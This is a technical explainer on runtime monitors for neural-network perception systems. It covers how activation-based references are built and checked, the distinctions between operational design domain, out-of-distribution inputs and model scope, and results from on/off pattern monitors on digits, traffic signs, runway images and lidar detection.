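# Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks: How Monitors Are Built, Used and Tested

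## What a runtime monitor for a neural network does

A runtime monitor for a neural network is a separate program that runs beside the network while it is in use and raises an alarm when there is reason to distrust the network's answer. Engineers want monitors mainly for perception, which means turning camera images or other sensor signals into a description of the surroundings, such as whether a pedestrian is in the road or where a runway lies. Some perception tasks have no workable solution other than a neural network. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) give the example of detecting pedestrians in ordinary colour images in their survey of the field, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. They also point out that a network can be wrong with high confidence, so its confidence score is a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

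A monitor gives the rest of the system, such as a braking controller or a pilot, the chance to disregard the network's answer before it does harm, but it does not make the network more accurate.

### The network and its data

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes a new list from it and passes that list to the next layer. The first list is the input, which for an image means the colour values of its pixels. The last list is the output. A classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, has one output number for each class and picks the class with the largest. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, a tutorial, write the whole computation as a composition of functions,

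$$f(x) = f^L(f^{L-1}(\ldots f^2(f^1(x))\ldots))$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $f^l$ is the computation of layer $l$.

Each neuron in a layer produces one number in the layer's output. It multiplies each number from the preceding layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0, x)$, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A layer with 84 neurons therefore produces 84 activations for every image, and a monitor can use these instead of the pixels.

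The weights come from training. Engineers collect examples with known right answers (labels) and split them into three sets that share no examples. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to make related choices, such as when to stop training or where to set a threshold. They hold back the test set until the end, then use it to estimate how well the finished network will do on inputs it has never processed.

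A random split does not always keep training, validation and test data separate. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They split the images by runway into 6,410 training images of 22 runways, 1,458 validation images of 5 others, and 2,212 test images of 79 more. Images of the same runway look so alike that a random split would have put near-copies of training images in the validation set.

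### Why ordinary runtime verification does not carry over

Computer scientists were monitoring running programs long before deep learning, a practice called runtime verification. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) describes the classical form, in which a monitor receives the sequence of events that a program emits, called its trace, and returns a verdict on whether the trace satisfies a given property. In a standard example, a program that steps through a list must check that another item exists before fetching it. The monitor follows the trace event by event and reports a violation if a fetch has no successful check just before it.

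A monitor is designed to check a property, so the property has to be defined first. According to *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a working group's report on runtime verification, a monitor needs either an explicit specification from the user or an implicit one based on a general understanding of what the program should do. The same approach works for physical machines as long as the rule and the measurement are in the same terms. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot in a factory that must not collide with a human. Engineers can turn that aim into a comparison between the robot's braking distance and the distance to the nearest obstacle that its laser reports.

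This approach does not work for perception, first because nobody can write the specification. No rule over pixel values defines a pedestrian, which is why engineers train a network from examples. Ferreira and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of working around this with an emergency brake that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it for a moving vehicle. A laser detects an obstacle but not what kind it is, so a rule over laser readings would have to stop the car for every obstacle. The camera image contains the difference, but not in a form that a rule over raw pixels could use. Even the conditions of use are often only partly written down. According to the 2023 tutorial, they frequently exist only implicitly, in the developers' choice of images.

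The other obstacle is that the correct answer is not available during operation. In ordinary runtime verification, the monitor can often read the state of the system and compare it with the rule. An object detector can miss an object, report one that does not exist, assign the wrong class or get the size wrong, and identifying any of these errors requires knowing what is really in the scene. If another program could supply that information, the network would be unnecessary.

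Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, describe monitoring neural networks as a move from behaviour-based to data-based verification. Monitors for networks examine the data that a network produces, while classical monitors mostly examine the order of a program's actions. Network monitors also do not come from a formal specification. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, suggest that one can still treat "this input resembles what the network handled correctly in training" as the property and check each new input against it. An input that breaches this property is unfamiliar, so the network's output is suspect but not necessarily wrong.

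Since nobody can observe the errors directly, monitors have to find them indirectly. Cheng and colleagues list four routes in the tutorial:

- Redundancy. The monitor compares the network's answer with one from another sensor, for instance the objects found in a camera image with those found by lidar, a laser scanner.
- Domain knowledge. The monitor rejects answers that conflict with something known about the world, such as Newton's laws. A car that shifts by fifty metres between two video frames is a mistake whatever the score attached to it.
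- Consistency over time. A pedestrian who disappears for one frame and returns in the next has probably not left the road.
- The network's own decision mechanism. The monitor reads activations inside the network and compares them with the activations that familiar inputs produce.

Monitors can use redundancy, domain knowledge or consistency over time to check any perception software, whether or not it uses machine learning. Reading the decision mechanism works only for neural networks. It requires access to the network's layers and stored data for comparison, but no second sensor or physical law.

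### The three phases

Most monitors that read a network's activations go through the same three phases, two before the system goes into service and one during operation.

1. Collect. The input to this phase is a finished network and a set of known data, usually the training set. Engineers choose a layer to monitor, run every example through the network and record the activations of that layer. The output is one list of numbers per example, commonly sorted by class.
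2. Build the reference. The input is the recorded lists. A program condenses them into a compact description of familiar behaviour, for example the lowest and the highest value that each neuron reached. The output is this description, the reference, which has to be small enough to store and quick to consult.
3. Check. The input is the reference and a new image, or whatever else the sensors deliver. The network computes its answer as usual, and the monitor tests whether the activations of the monitored layer fit the reference for the class that the network chose. The output is the network's answer together with a verdict, acceptance or alarm.

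The check requires little extra computation on the network's side. *Outside the Box* (2019), which introduced one of the best-known monitors of this type, notes that the network does not need to run twice, because it already computes the activations while producing its answer.

In a toy example from Wu and colleagues, the monitored layer has two neurons. Four training inputs that the network correctly put in class 1 produced the activations (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). These pairs form a low group and a high group, so the reference stores a set of ranges for each. In the low group, the first neuron ranges from 0.078 to 0.222 and the second from 0.062 to 0.162. In the high group, the ranges are 0.69 to 0.79 and 0.61 to 0.71. The network then assigns two new inputs to class 1. The monitor accepts the first, whose activations (0.14, 0.13) fit the low group,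 and rejects the second, whose activations (0.58, 0.56) fit neither group.

The example also shows how much the monitor's decisions depend on the second phase. If the reference had been coarser, with a single range per neuron for all four pairs (0.078 to 0.79 and 0.062 to 0.71), the monitor would have accepted the input it rejected, even with the same data and network.

In an example from the 2018 paper by Cheng and colleagues, a network classifies a scooter as a car. No correctly classified training image of a car produced the same combination of active and inactive neurons in the monitored layer, so the monitor reports that the decision may be problematic. Cheng and colleagues see a second use for such reports. If they become frequent, what the network encounters on the road has probably drifted away from the training data, and the developers should update the network.

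### The recording takes place after training

Engineers normally build these monitors after training has finished, although descriptions often refer to patterns that occurred "in training". In the procedure of Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, engineers complete the standard training, then feed the training data to the network again and record the values. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) considers only networks whose parameters are all fixed, and its algorithm builds the monitor by looping over the training set. Wu and colleagues also require the parameters to be fixed.

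The activations are recorded in a replay after training because each training step changes the weights, so the same image produces different activations early and late in training. A log from the early steps would not describe the final network. The replay shows how the network that will go into service responds to data whose right answers are known.

Engineers can add a monitor to a network that somebody else trained if they have suitable data to replay. The monitor doesn't change the weights, so the network's answers stay the same. But if the developers retrain the network, the old reference no longer matches it and they have to collect the values again.

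Some monitors are part of the network itself, which is trained both to answer and to reject doubtful inputs. Ferreira and colleagues consider it a drawback that changing such a monitor means retraining the whole model.

### What counts as an input to distrust

A monitor's alarm can mean that the system is outside its intended conditions of use, that the input is unlike the training data, or that the network is wrong, depending on what the designers wanted to detect. The runway detector of Dario and colleagues is a useful example for distinguishing these meanings.

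The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is specified to work. The term comes from automated driving, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted it for machine learning in aircraft. For the runway detector, the ODD requires the aircraft to be inside an approach cone, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side, with limits on roll, pitch and yaw. It also requires distinctive runway markings, a full view of the runway, and clear daylight without fog or rain. The roll limit is 10 degrees, so an image from an aircraft banked at 15 degrees violates the ODD even if the runway is clearly visible. A monitor can detect this violation using satellite positioning and motion sensors, without the image.

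An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. Suppose the aircraft is well inside the cone on a clear day, but a camera fault covers the picture with heavy noise. The position and weather comply with the ODD, but no picture in the training set looks like this one.

The model scope is the set of inputs on which a particular network is right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define it formally. Let $\Omega(x)$ be the true answer for an input $x$ and $f(x)$ the network's answer. The scope of $f$ is

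$$D_f = \{x \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

and a perfect monitor would return 0 (accept) for every input in $D_f$ and 1 (reject) for every other. Inputs outside the set are out-of-model-scope (OMS). In the landing case, this could be a clean daylight image of an ordinary runway on which the network draws its box in slightly the wrong place. Dario and colleagues count a detection as correct only if the overlap of the predicted and the true box makes up at least 70% of the area that the two cover together.

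Engineers write the ODD, the collected data determine the training distribution, and the scope depends on the particular weights of one network. Replacing that network with another trained on the same images changes the scope but not the ODD or the training distribution. The scope is also the only one of these three boundaries that nobody can test directly in operation, because the test would require the true answer. A monitor instead uses its reference, an estimate of where the network can be relied on.

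### Kinds of shift, and some competing usages

Engineers distinguish between ways an input can differ from the training data. Covariate shift changes the form of the input but not its meaning, as when weather, lighting or a noisy sensor degrades a picture of a familiar scene. Semantic shift changes the content. Dario and colleagues count new classes of object, new attributes of known classes and unusual interactions between objects as semantic shift.

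Ferreira and colleagues define semantic shift more narrowly, as covering only objects of classes that the network was built to recognise, such as people in winter coats seen by a pedestrian detector trained in summer, or an overturned truck. They call an object of any other class a novelty, such as a dog crossing the road in front of a network with no output for dogs. The distinction is useful in practice because noise filtering or a backup sensor may deal with covariate shift but will not help with semantic shift such as the winter coats. The network cannot classify a novelty correctly, so there is no better answer to recover from the network.

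The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses "OOD" to mean novelty, applying it to samples that belong to no category in the training set. A monitor that is good at "OOD detection" in this sense may never have processed a foggy image.

"Model scope" has a second meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) starts from EASA guidance that names the input, the output and the "situation representation" as the three targets for monitoring. The paper takes the situation representation to be the network's internal representation of the scene, and calls an input out-of-model-scope if that representation lacks the features that the network's final stage relies on. By this definition, an input can be out of scope even when the network happens to answer correctly, which the definition of Guérin and colleagues rules out.

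The edge of the training distribution is hard to locate. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their network classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. These accuracies don't show at what brightness a picture stops belonging to the distribution. They argue that, strictly, only the training data indisputably belong to it.

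### The sets do not coincide

The runway study shows that the inputs inside the ODD, the inputs that resemble the training data, and the inputs the network gets right can differ widely. The choice between the three meanings therefore matters in practice.

A training set can contain inputs from outside the ODD. Before training, Dario and colleagues removed 4,344 of the 12,212 synthetic training images in a public landing dataset because they lay outside the approach cone, which left 7,868. In their diagrams, they draw the training distribution and the model scope inside the ODD, but they present this as a convention.

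A network can answer correctly on an unfamiliar input. When Dario and colleagues added the heaviest of their three levels of artificial fog to the test images, the network was wrong on 29.3% of them and still found the runway in the rest. (Fog also breaches the written ODD, but the dataset has no weather records, so a check of position and attitude could not have caught it.) Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images. Both sets of images differ plainly from the training data, so a monitor that rejected everything unfamiliar would reject both. It would usually be right to reject the noisy images, but most of the answers it rejected in fog would be correct.

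A network can also give a wrong answer on a familiar input. The CIFAR-10 network of Guérin and colleagues misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had been trained on. The runway detector was wrong on 20.2% of the unaltered test images. Some of those images lay outside the cone or looked unusual, so Dario and colleagues applied one check for the ODD and another for unusual images. Images that passed both checks and still led to a wrong answer made up 12.7% of the test set. Since the two checks together rejected about a third of all images, the error rate among those that passed was still close to one in five, hardly better than with no check. The check for unusual images was crude and covered only brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, so a finer one might have removed more of the errors. But it could have removed them all only if every error came from an unusual-looking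 image, and the 127 misclassified training images are evidence against that. This is why Guérin and colleagues want to judge monitors by the errors they catch, whatever the inputs look like.

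## Which values are collected, from which data and which layer

To build a reference, engineers must decide which inputs to replay through the trained network, which layer to read, and how many of its values to keep. Each decision affects what the monitor will later accept.

### Which inputs to record

Cheng and colleagues record a training image's activations for class $c$ only if the image is labelled $c$ and the network also assigns it to $c$. If the reference included misclassified images, the monitor would accept similar mistakes later. The filter discards few images, since their network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, classified 99.34% of its training images correctly, and their network for German traffic signs 99.98%. Because the filter relies on labels, someone who adds a monitor to another team's network needs labelled images.

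Wu and colleagues keep the errors, but in a separate set. For each class $y$ and monitored layer $\ell$ they collect

$$V^{c}_{y,\ell} = \{f^{\ell}(x) \mid \text{label } y,\ \text{answer } y\}, \qquad V^{inc}_{y,\ell} = \{f^{\ell}(x) \mid \text{label other than } y,\ \text{answer } y\}$$

where $f^{\ell}(x)$ is the list of activations that input $x$ produces in layer $\ell$. In their two-neuron example, the network also assigned two inputs of class 2 to class 1, with activations (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). These points lie between the low and the high group of correct inputs. A reference with a single range per neuron would include both of them, and an engineer who had thrown the errors away would have no sign that it was too coarse. With both sets in store, the monitor can answer "uncertainty" when a new input fits the correct and the incorrect examples alike.

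The drawback is that an accurate network makes few errors to learn from. The MNIST network of Wu and colleagues correctly classified 99.76% of 60,000 training images, which leaves about 144 errors, or roughly 14 per class.

Monitors that are trained classifiers need examples of errors in their training data. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a small network to recognise lidar frames in which an object detector had missed an object. Only 3,040 of their 22,507 training frames contained a miss, so they had to rebalance the data to stop the error-free frames from dominating.

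Sorting the recorded values by class can make the monitor stricter. Suppose a network calls a truck a car, and the activations look like those of other trucks. A monitor that pools the values from all classes would accept the answer because the pool contains similar values, but one that compares the activations only with those recorded for cars might reject it. Keeping a separate reference for each class also lets engineers monitor only the classes that matter most. Cheng and colleagues, for example, built a traffic-sign monitor for stop signs only. However, each reference is then built from fewer examples and may need its own settings. Wu and colleagues found that some digits were much more sensitive to the settings than others.

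The choice of data also depends on the conditions of use. Dario and colleagues built both the runway detector and the monitor's reference only from training images inside the approach cone. If they had also included the discarded images in the reference, the monitor would have treated views from outside the ODD as familiar.

### Data held back for tuning

A monitor of this kind accepts every correctly classified training image, because those images define its reference. The training set therefore can't be used to estimate how often it will raise false alarms. At its strictest setting, Cheng and colleagues' stop-sign monitor found unfamiliar patterns in 32.92% of the validation images, although the network misclassified only 3.27%. They used the validation images to relax the monitor step by step until an alarm was reasonably likely to coincide with an error.

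This works only if the validation images are not near-copies of recorded images. Even a very strict monitor will accept near-copies, so the engineers will choose a setting that causes too many false alarms in service. Dario and colleagues split their data by runway, which protects both the monitor and the network from this overlap. In the *TRIM* study, successive lidar frames were half a second apart, so Yatbaz and colleagues kept each 20-second driving scene whole and assigned 560 scenes to training, 140 to validation and 150 to testing.

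Engineers who tune a monitor on the validation set need other data to judge it. The usual measure in this literature is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct case. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1. The best version of TRIM reached 0.736 on the validation scenes and 0.704 on the test scenes. Yatbaz and colleagues attribute the gap to variation between scenes, though choosing the settings on the validation scenes may also have contributed.

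### Turning a convolutional layer into one vector

In a fully connected layer, where every neuron takes input from the whole preceding layer, the activations form a list. Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, in which small filters slide across the image. Each filter produces one number at each position, so its output is a grid, called a channel or activation map. A layer with $C$ filters and maps of $H$ by $W$ positions outputs $C \times H \times W$ numbers.

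A monitor can treat each position in a feature map as a separate neuron. Cheng and colleagues point out that a convolutional layer is equivalent to a fully connected layer in which the missing connections have weight zero. Treating positions separately loses no information, but 128 maps of 100 by 100 positions would give 1.28 million values per image.

The alternative is pooling, which replaces each map by a few summary numbers. TRIM computes five for each channel $c$:

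$$s_c = [\mu_c,\ \sigma_c,\ m_c,\ p_{5,c},\ p_{95,c}]$$

For each channel, the monitor computes the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles over all positions. It reads three layers with 128, 256 and 256 channels, which gives $5 \times 640 = 3{,}200$ numbers per frame. It scales each layer's vector to the same length before joining them, so that a layer with large activations does not dominate the others.

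Pooling a feature map to its mean or maximum discards position. A distant pedestrian affects only a few places on the map, so it hardly changes the mean. The maximum may still reflect a local peak, but not its location.

Reducing a layer's maps to summary statistics may make a monitor less effective. In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) tested monitors for missed objects on two public driving datasets, KITTI and NuScenes. A monitor that used the complete maps of the last layer reached an AUROC of 0.804 on KITTI and 0.892 on NuScenes. A method that reduced the maps to their mean, maximum and standard deviation reached 0.600 and 0.732. The reduction may not explain the whole difference, because the complete maps went into a much larger classifier than the summaries did.

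Yatbaz and colleagues used a compromise between the two to combine layers of different resolution. They averaged neighbouring positions until all the maps had the same size, then stacked them. This keeps a rough layout of the scene but loses fine detail.

### Close to the output or further back

The usual advice is to collect values from a layer close to the output. Cheng and colleagues argue that neurons there generally represent the high-level features on which the decision is based, whereas early layers respond to features such as edges. Late layers are also small. The layers Cheng's team monitored, directly before the output, had 40 neurons in the digit network and 84 in the traffic-sign network.

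A late layer contains only the information that earlier layers passed on. If a detector has failed to register a pedestrian, the values in its last layers may be similar to those for an empty road.

Wu and colleagues compared the last four layers of their networks. For MNIST, the output layer was the best place to monitor. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the fourth-to-last layer did better than the last three in most cases. They concluded that there was not yet a general law for predicting the best layer.

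The strongest evidence for using activations from earlier layers comes from 3D object detection with lidar. Lidar returns are sparse, and in the 2024 study Yatbaz and colleagues suspected that the final activations would not retain enough information to reveal a missed object. They used two common detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, and labelled a frame as an error if the detector missed any object. They then trained the same kind of classifier on activations from each of three depths: the encoded point cloud before it enters the backbone (the main feature-extracting part of the detector), the middle of the backbone, and its end. The table gives the AUROC at each depth and later results from TRIM, which also uses activations from the neck, a stage after the backbone that brings features back to a higher resolution.

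| Layer read | Yatbaz and colleagues, 2024: PointPillars on KITTI | Yatbaz and colleagues, 2024: CenterPoint on NuScenes | Yatbaz and colleagues, 2026: CenterPoint on NuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded point cloud | 0.842 | 0.920 | not tested |
| Middle of the backbone (for CenterPoint, its first block) | 0.837 | 0.933 | 0.661 |
| End of the backbone | 0.804 | 0.892 | 0.694 |
| Neck | not tested | not tested | 0.637 |
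| All layers tested, combined | 0.831 | 0.929 | 0.692 |

In the 2024 results, both earlier depths beat the last layer on both datasets. On KITTI, the gain came from fewer false alarms. With the encoded point cloud, the monitor correctly passed 77.6% of the error-free frames, against 62.7% with the last layer, but it caught fewer of the frames with a miss (75.2% against 81.1%). On NuScenes, the monitor passed more error-free frames and caught more frames with a miss when it used the middle layer instead of the last.

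Early layers also take longer to read because their maps have a higher resolution. On an ordinary processor, the monitor took 54.3 milliseconds per frame for the encoded point cloud, 9.4 for the middle layer and 5.0 for the last. The combination took 4.9 because it shrinks the larger maps first.

The scores in the last column are not comparable with the others, because TRIM counts only misses in a corridor ahead of the car and uses a looser test of whether the detector found an object. The ranking of the layers is still informative. The two studies name the layers differently, but both include the first backbone block of CenterPoint, which has 128 channels. This block gave better results than the end of the backbone in the 2024 study but worse results in the 2026 study. Pooling is a plausible explanation. The 2024 monitor read whole maps and could use the earlier block's finer grid, while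 TRIM reduces every map to five numbers, so the finer grid helps little and the later block benefits from having twice as many channels. Neither study tested this, but it suggests that engineers should choose the layer and the pooling together.

The evidence for late layers is stronger for detecting out-of-distribution images. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) compared layers across several architectures without training them for the task, and most did best near the final layer. Using a single intermediate layer instead brought small and inconsistent gains at best.

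*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports larger gains, but from an idealised procedure that uses the test data to pick the best hidden layer, which no monitor in service could do. The initial layers looked promising for covariate shift, and the best layer changed with the kind of shift. Some layers separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs well but with the scores reversed, so a monitor that applied its threshold in the usual direction would accept the inputs it should reject.

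*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025), which studies accuracy rather than monitoring, suggests that intermediate layers are less sensitive to distribution shift than the layer just before the output. If a layer hardly changes in fog, a monitor that uses it will raise few alarms in those conditions. This is useful when the network still predicts correctly but dangerous when it doesn't.

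So the choice of layer depends on the failure the monitor is meant to catch, and engineers have to try several layers on validation data that contain such failures. Ferreira and colleagues note that reading several layers at once makes the choice less critical. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) records all hidden neurons in a demonstration on a small network with two inputs. More layers are not always better, though. TRIM scored highest with the two backbone blocks (0.704), and adding the neck lowered the score to 0.692, slightly below that of the second block alone.

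### Selecting neurons within a layer

Even one layer can be too large for some references. Cheng and colleagues store on/off patterns in a data structure that in practice handles about 200 neurons. Wu and colleagues report that building such a reference for a layer of 84 neurons used up their 8 gigabytes of memory.

Cheng and colleagues therefore propose to keep only the neurons that most influence the decision. Let $n_c$ be the output number for class $c$ and $n_i$ the activation of neuron $i$ in the monitored layer. They compute

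$$\left|\frac{\partial n_c}{\partial n_i}\right|$$

which measures how strongly the output for the class responds to a small change in that neuron, and keep the neurons for which it is large. The absolute value is there because a neuron that counts heavily against a class matters as much as one that counts in its favour.

If the monitored layer comes directly before the output, and the output layer applies no non-linear function, the calculation becomes trivial. The output is then a weighted sum plus a constant,

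$$n_c = \sum_i w_{ci}\, n_i + b_c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial n_c}{\partial n_i} = w_{ci}$$

and the gradient is simply the weight that connects the neuron to the output. With weights of 1.2, −0.9 and 0.05 into the stop-sign output, an engineer would keep the first two neurons and drop the third. The ranking is the same for every image. Further back, the path to the output runs through ReLUs that are on for some images and off for others, so the gradient varies with the input and one has to combine it over many examples.

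For the stop-sign monitor, Cheng and colleagues kept only 21 of the 84 neurons. The other 63 may be in any state, so each recorded pattern matches $2^{63}$ patterns of the full layer. This makes the reference coarser and reduces false alarms, but an anomaly that shows only in the ignored neurons will go undetected. For instance, a neuron with almost no weight for "stop" may be strong evidence for another sign. References made of value ranges need only two numbers per neuron, so there is less reason to leave neurons out.

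### One vector per detected object

A classifier produces one output per image, but an object detector may detect a dozen objects or none. A monitor that judges each detected object needs a separate list of activations for each one.

How to get a vector for each object depends on the detector. YOLO detectors divide the image into a grid, and each cell proposes objects. Dario and colleagues used a small YOLO detector for the runway, and for every box it reported, they took the corresponding vector from the last layer before the output. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of the image, then passes each region through fully connected layers, which yield one vector per region. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes a monitor that uses values from these layers.

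For a detector, the filter for correct answers applies to boxes instead of images. Dario and colleagues recorded a vector only if its box had at least 70% overlap with the true runway, the same strict threshold they used to judge the detector. The more common threshold of 50% would have let loosely placed boxes into the reference, and the monitor would then have accepted such boxes.

Per-object vectors cannot be collected for objects that the detector misses, because those objects have no box. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore describe the whole frame in both of their studies of missed objects. Their monitors can report that the detector has probably missed something, but not what or where.

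## References made of on/off patterns

The simplest reference records whether each neuron was on or off. Cheng and colleagues introduced this kind of monitor in a 2018 paper. They saw the pattern of active neurons in a late layer as a record of which high-level features the network found in an image. On/off patterns also take little space, and computer scientists already had an efficient way to store large sets of them.

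### From activations to patterns

The monitored layer has to use ReLU. The monitor turns each activation $v$ into one bit:

$$p(v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A layer with activations (0.7, 0, 2.3, 0) has the activation pattern 1010. The monitor reads only this layer, so the other layers can use any non-linear function and the network can be any size.

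The reference for each class $c$, which Cheng and colleagues write as $\mathcal{Z}_c^0$, is the set of patterns from its correctly classified training images. The monitor raises an alarm if a new image's pattern is not in the set for the class the network predicted.

A set that contains only recorded patterns is very strict. A layer of 40 neurons has $2^{40}$ possible patterns, about 1.1 trillion, while MNIST has only about 6,000 training images for each digit. An ordinary new image of a seven can easily differ from every training image of a seven in at least one neuron, and the monitor would then reject it.

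### Enlarging each set

Cheng and colleagues therefore add every pattern that is close to a recorded one. They measure closeness by the Hamming distance $H$, the number of positions in which two patterns differ, and choose a radius $\gamma$ (gamma). The enlarged set, which they call the comfort zone of the class, grows one step at a time:

$$\mathcal{Z}_c^{\gamma} = \mathcal{Z}_c^{\gamma-1} \cup \{\, p \mid H(p, p') = 1 \text{ for some } p' \in \mathcal{Z}_c^{\gamma-1} \,\}$$

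In their example, the set contains only the pattern 001. Flipping the first bit gives 101, the second 011, and the third 000. With $\gamma = 1$, the set becomes {001, 101, 011, 000}. A second step would add every pattern one flip away from any of these four.

The sets grow quickly. For one pattern of 40 bits, there are 40 ways to flip one bit and $40 \times 39 / 2 = 780$ ways to flip two, so the number of patterns within distance 2 is

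$$1 + 40 + 780 = 821.$$

With 6,000 recorded patterns for a digit, the enlarged set contains at most about 4.9 million patterns, and fewer if the neighbourhoods overlap. That is still a tiny fraction of the 1.1 trillion possible patterns.

### Storing the patterns in a decision diagram

Searching a list of millions of patterns for every image would take too long on a small computer, so Cheng and colleagues store each set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a kind of flow chart that engineers have long used to check digital circuits. Following the chart means checking one bit at a time, in a fixed order, until reaching "in the set" or "not in the set".

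The diagram for {001, 101, 011, 000} starts with the first bit and works as follows:

- If the first two bits are 00, the pattern is in the set. The third bit makes no difference, because both 000 and 001 belong to the set.
- If they are 01 or 10, the diagram asks about the third bit. The pattern is in the set if that bit is 1.
- If they are 11, the pattern is not in the set.

A full tree for three bits has seven questions: one about the first bit, two about the second and four about the third. The diagram needs only four, because it skips questions whose answers make no difference and merges branches that continue identically. Here the branches for 01 and 10 lead to the same final question.

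A lookup checks each neuron at most once. Cheng and colleagues therefore state that lookup time is at worst linear in the number of monitored neurons, and that enlarging the set does not slow it down. With 40 neurons, a lookup takes at most 40 steps, whether the set contains ten patterns or ten million.

The diagram also lets the program enlarge the set with little computation, because the program never has to list the 821 neighbours of a pattern. Instead, it uses existential quantification, an operation that ignores one bit. Applying it to each bit of {001} in turn gives -01, 0-1 and 00-, where the dash means the bit can have either value. The union of these three is the enlarged set from the example. For larger layers, the program does this for every neuron in turn, merges the results and repeats the round $\gamma$ times.

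The method's weakness is that the diagram can become very large, depending on the set and the order of the questions. One example is the set of all 40-bit patterns whose second half repeats the first. If the questions go through the bits from left to right, the diagram has to keep all $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible first halves apart before it can compare them with the second half. If the order is bit 1, bit 21, bit 2, bit 22, and so on, the diagram can compare each pair at once and needs only 60 questions in total. Engineers can use heuristics to find a good order before deployment, but as Cheng and colleagues note in the 2023 tutorial, finding the best one is NP-complete in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

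In the worst case, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The 2018 paper puts the practical limit at about 200 variables, one for each monitored neuron, but Wu and colleagues ran out of memory with 84.

### Results on digits and traffic signs

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on two image classifiers. One, which classifies MNIST digits, has two convolutional layers, then fully connected layers of 320, 160, 80 and 40 neurons, and an output for each of the ten digits. The researchers monitored all 40 neurons of its last hidden layer. This network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images.

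They published the share of images that raised an alarm and the share of those alarms that coincided with a misclassification. From these and the error rate, one can calculate how many of the network's errors the monitor caught. For $\gamma = 0$,

$$\frac{\text{alarm rate} \times \text{share of alarms that are errors}}{\text{error rate}} = \frac{0.0766 \times 0.1070}{0.0119} \approx 0.69.$$

The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

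| $\gamma$ | Images with an alarm | Alarms that are real errors | Errors caught | False alarms per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | about 69% | 684 |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | about 37% | 157 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | about 16% | 41 |

The patterns clearly carry information about errors. Alarms raised at random would coincide with an error 1.19% of the time, and alarms from even the strictest monitor are nine times as likely to do so. At $\gamma = 2$, they are about 27 times as likely, but two in three alarms are still false and the monitor misses about 100 of the 119 errors in 10,000 images.

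The row for $\gamma = 0$ shows that the monitor missed 31% of the errors even without any enlargement. Each of those misclassified images had exactly the same pattern as some training image that the network had correctly assigned to the same class. No choice of radius can catch these errors, so a monitor would need more information than the on/off states of these 40 neurons.

The traffic-sign network distinguishes 43 kinds of sign. The next table gives the results of the stop-sign monitor, which reads 21 selected neurons.

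| $\gamma$ | Images with an alarm | Alarms that are real errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The network's published error rate of 3.27% covers all 43 classes, but the alarms come from the monitor for one class, so the same method cannot give the share of errors caught. The sample also seems small. The percentages fit a sample of 240 images with 79, 36, 17 and 11 alarms, of which 8, 7, 7 and 6 were errors. If those are the real counts, enlarging the reference set removed 66 of 71 false alarms with only two fewer errors caught, a much better trade-off than on MNIST. But the 54.54% would then rest on 11 alarms, and a few more images could change it considerably.

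Cheng and colleagues also applied the method to a highway-driving system in which a network uses lane markings and the boxes around detected vehicles to pick out the car ahead. They gave no error or alarm rates for this system.

### Choosing the radius on validation data

Engineers relax the monitor using validation images, raising $\gamma$ by one at a time until an alarm is also likely to mean a misclassification. Cheng and colleagues don't give a numerical threshold for "likely", so the engineers have to choose one.

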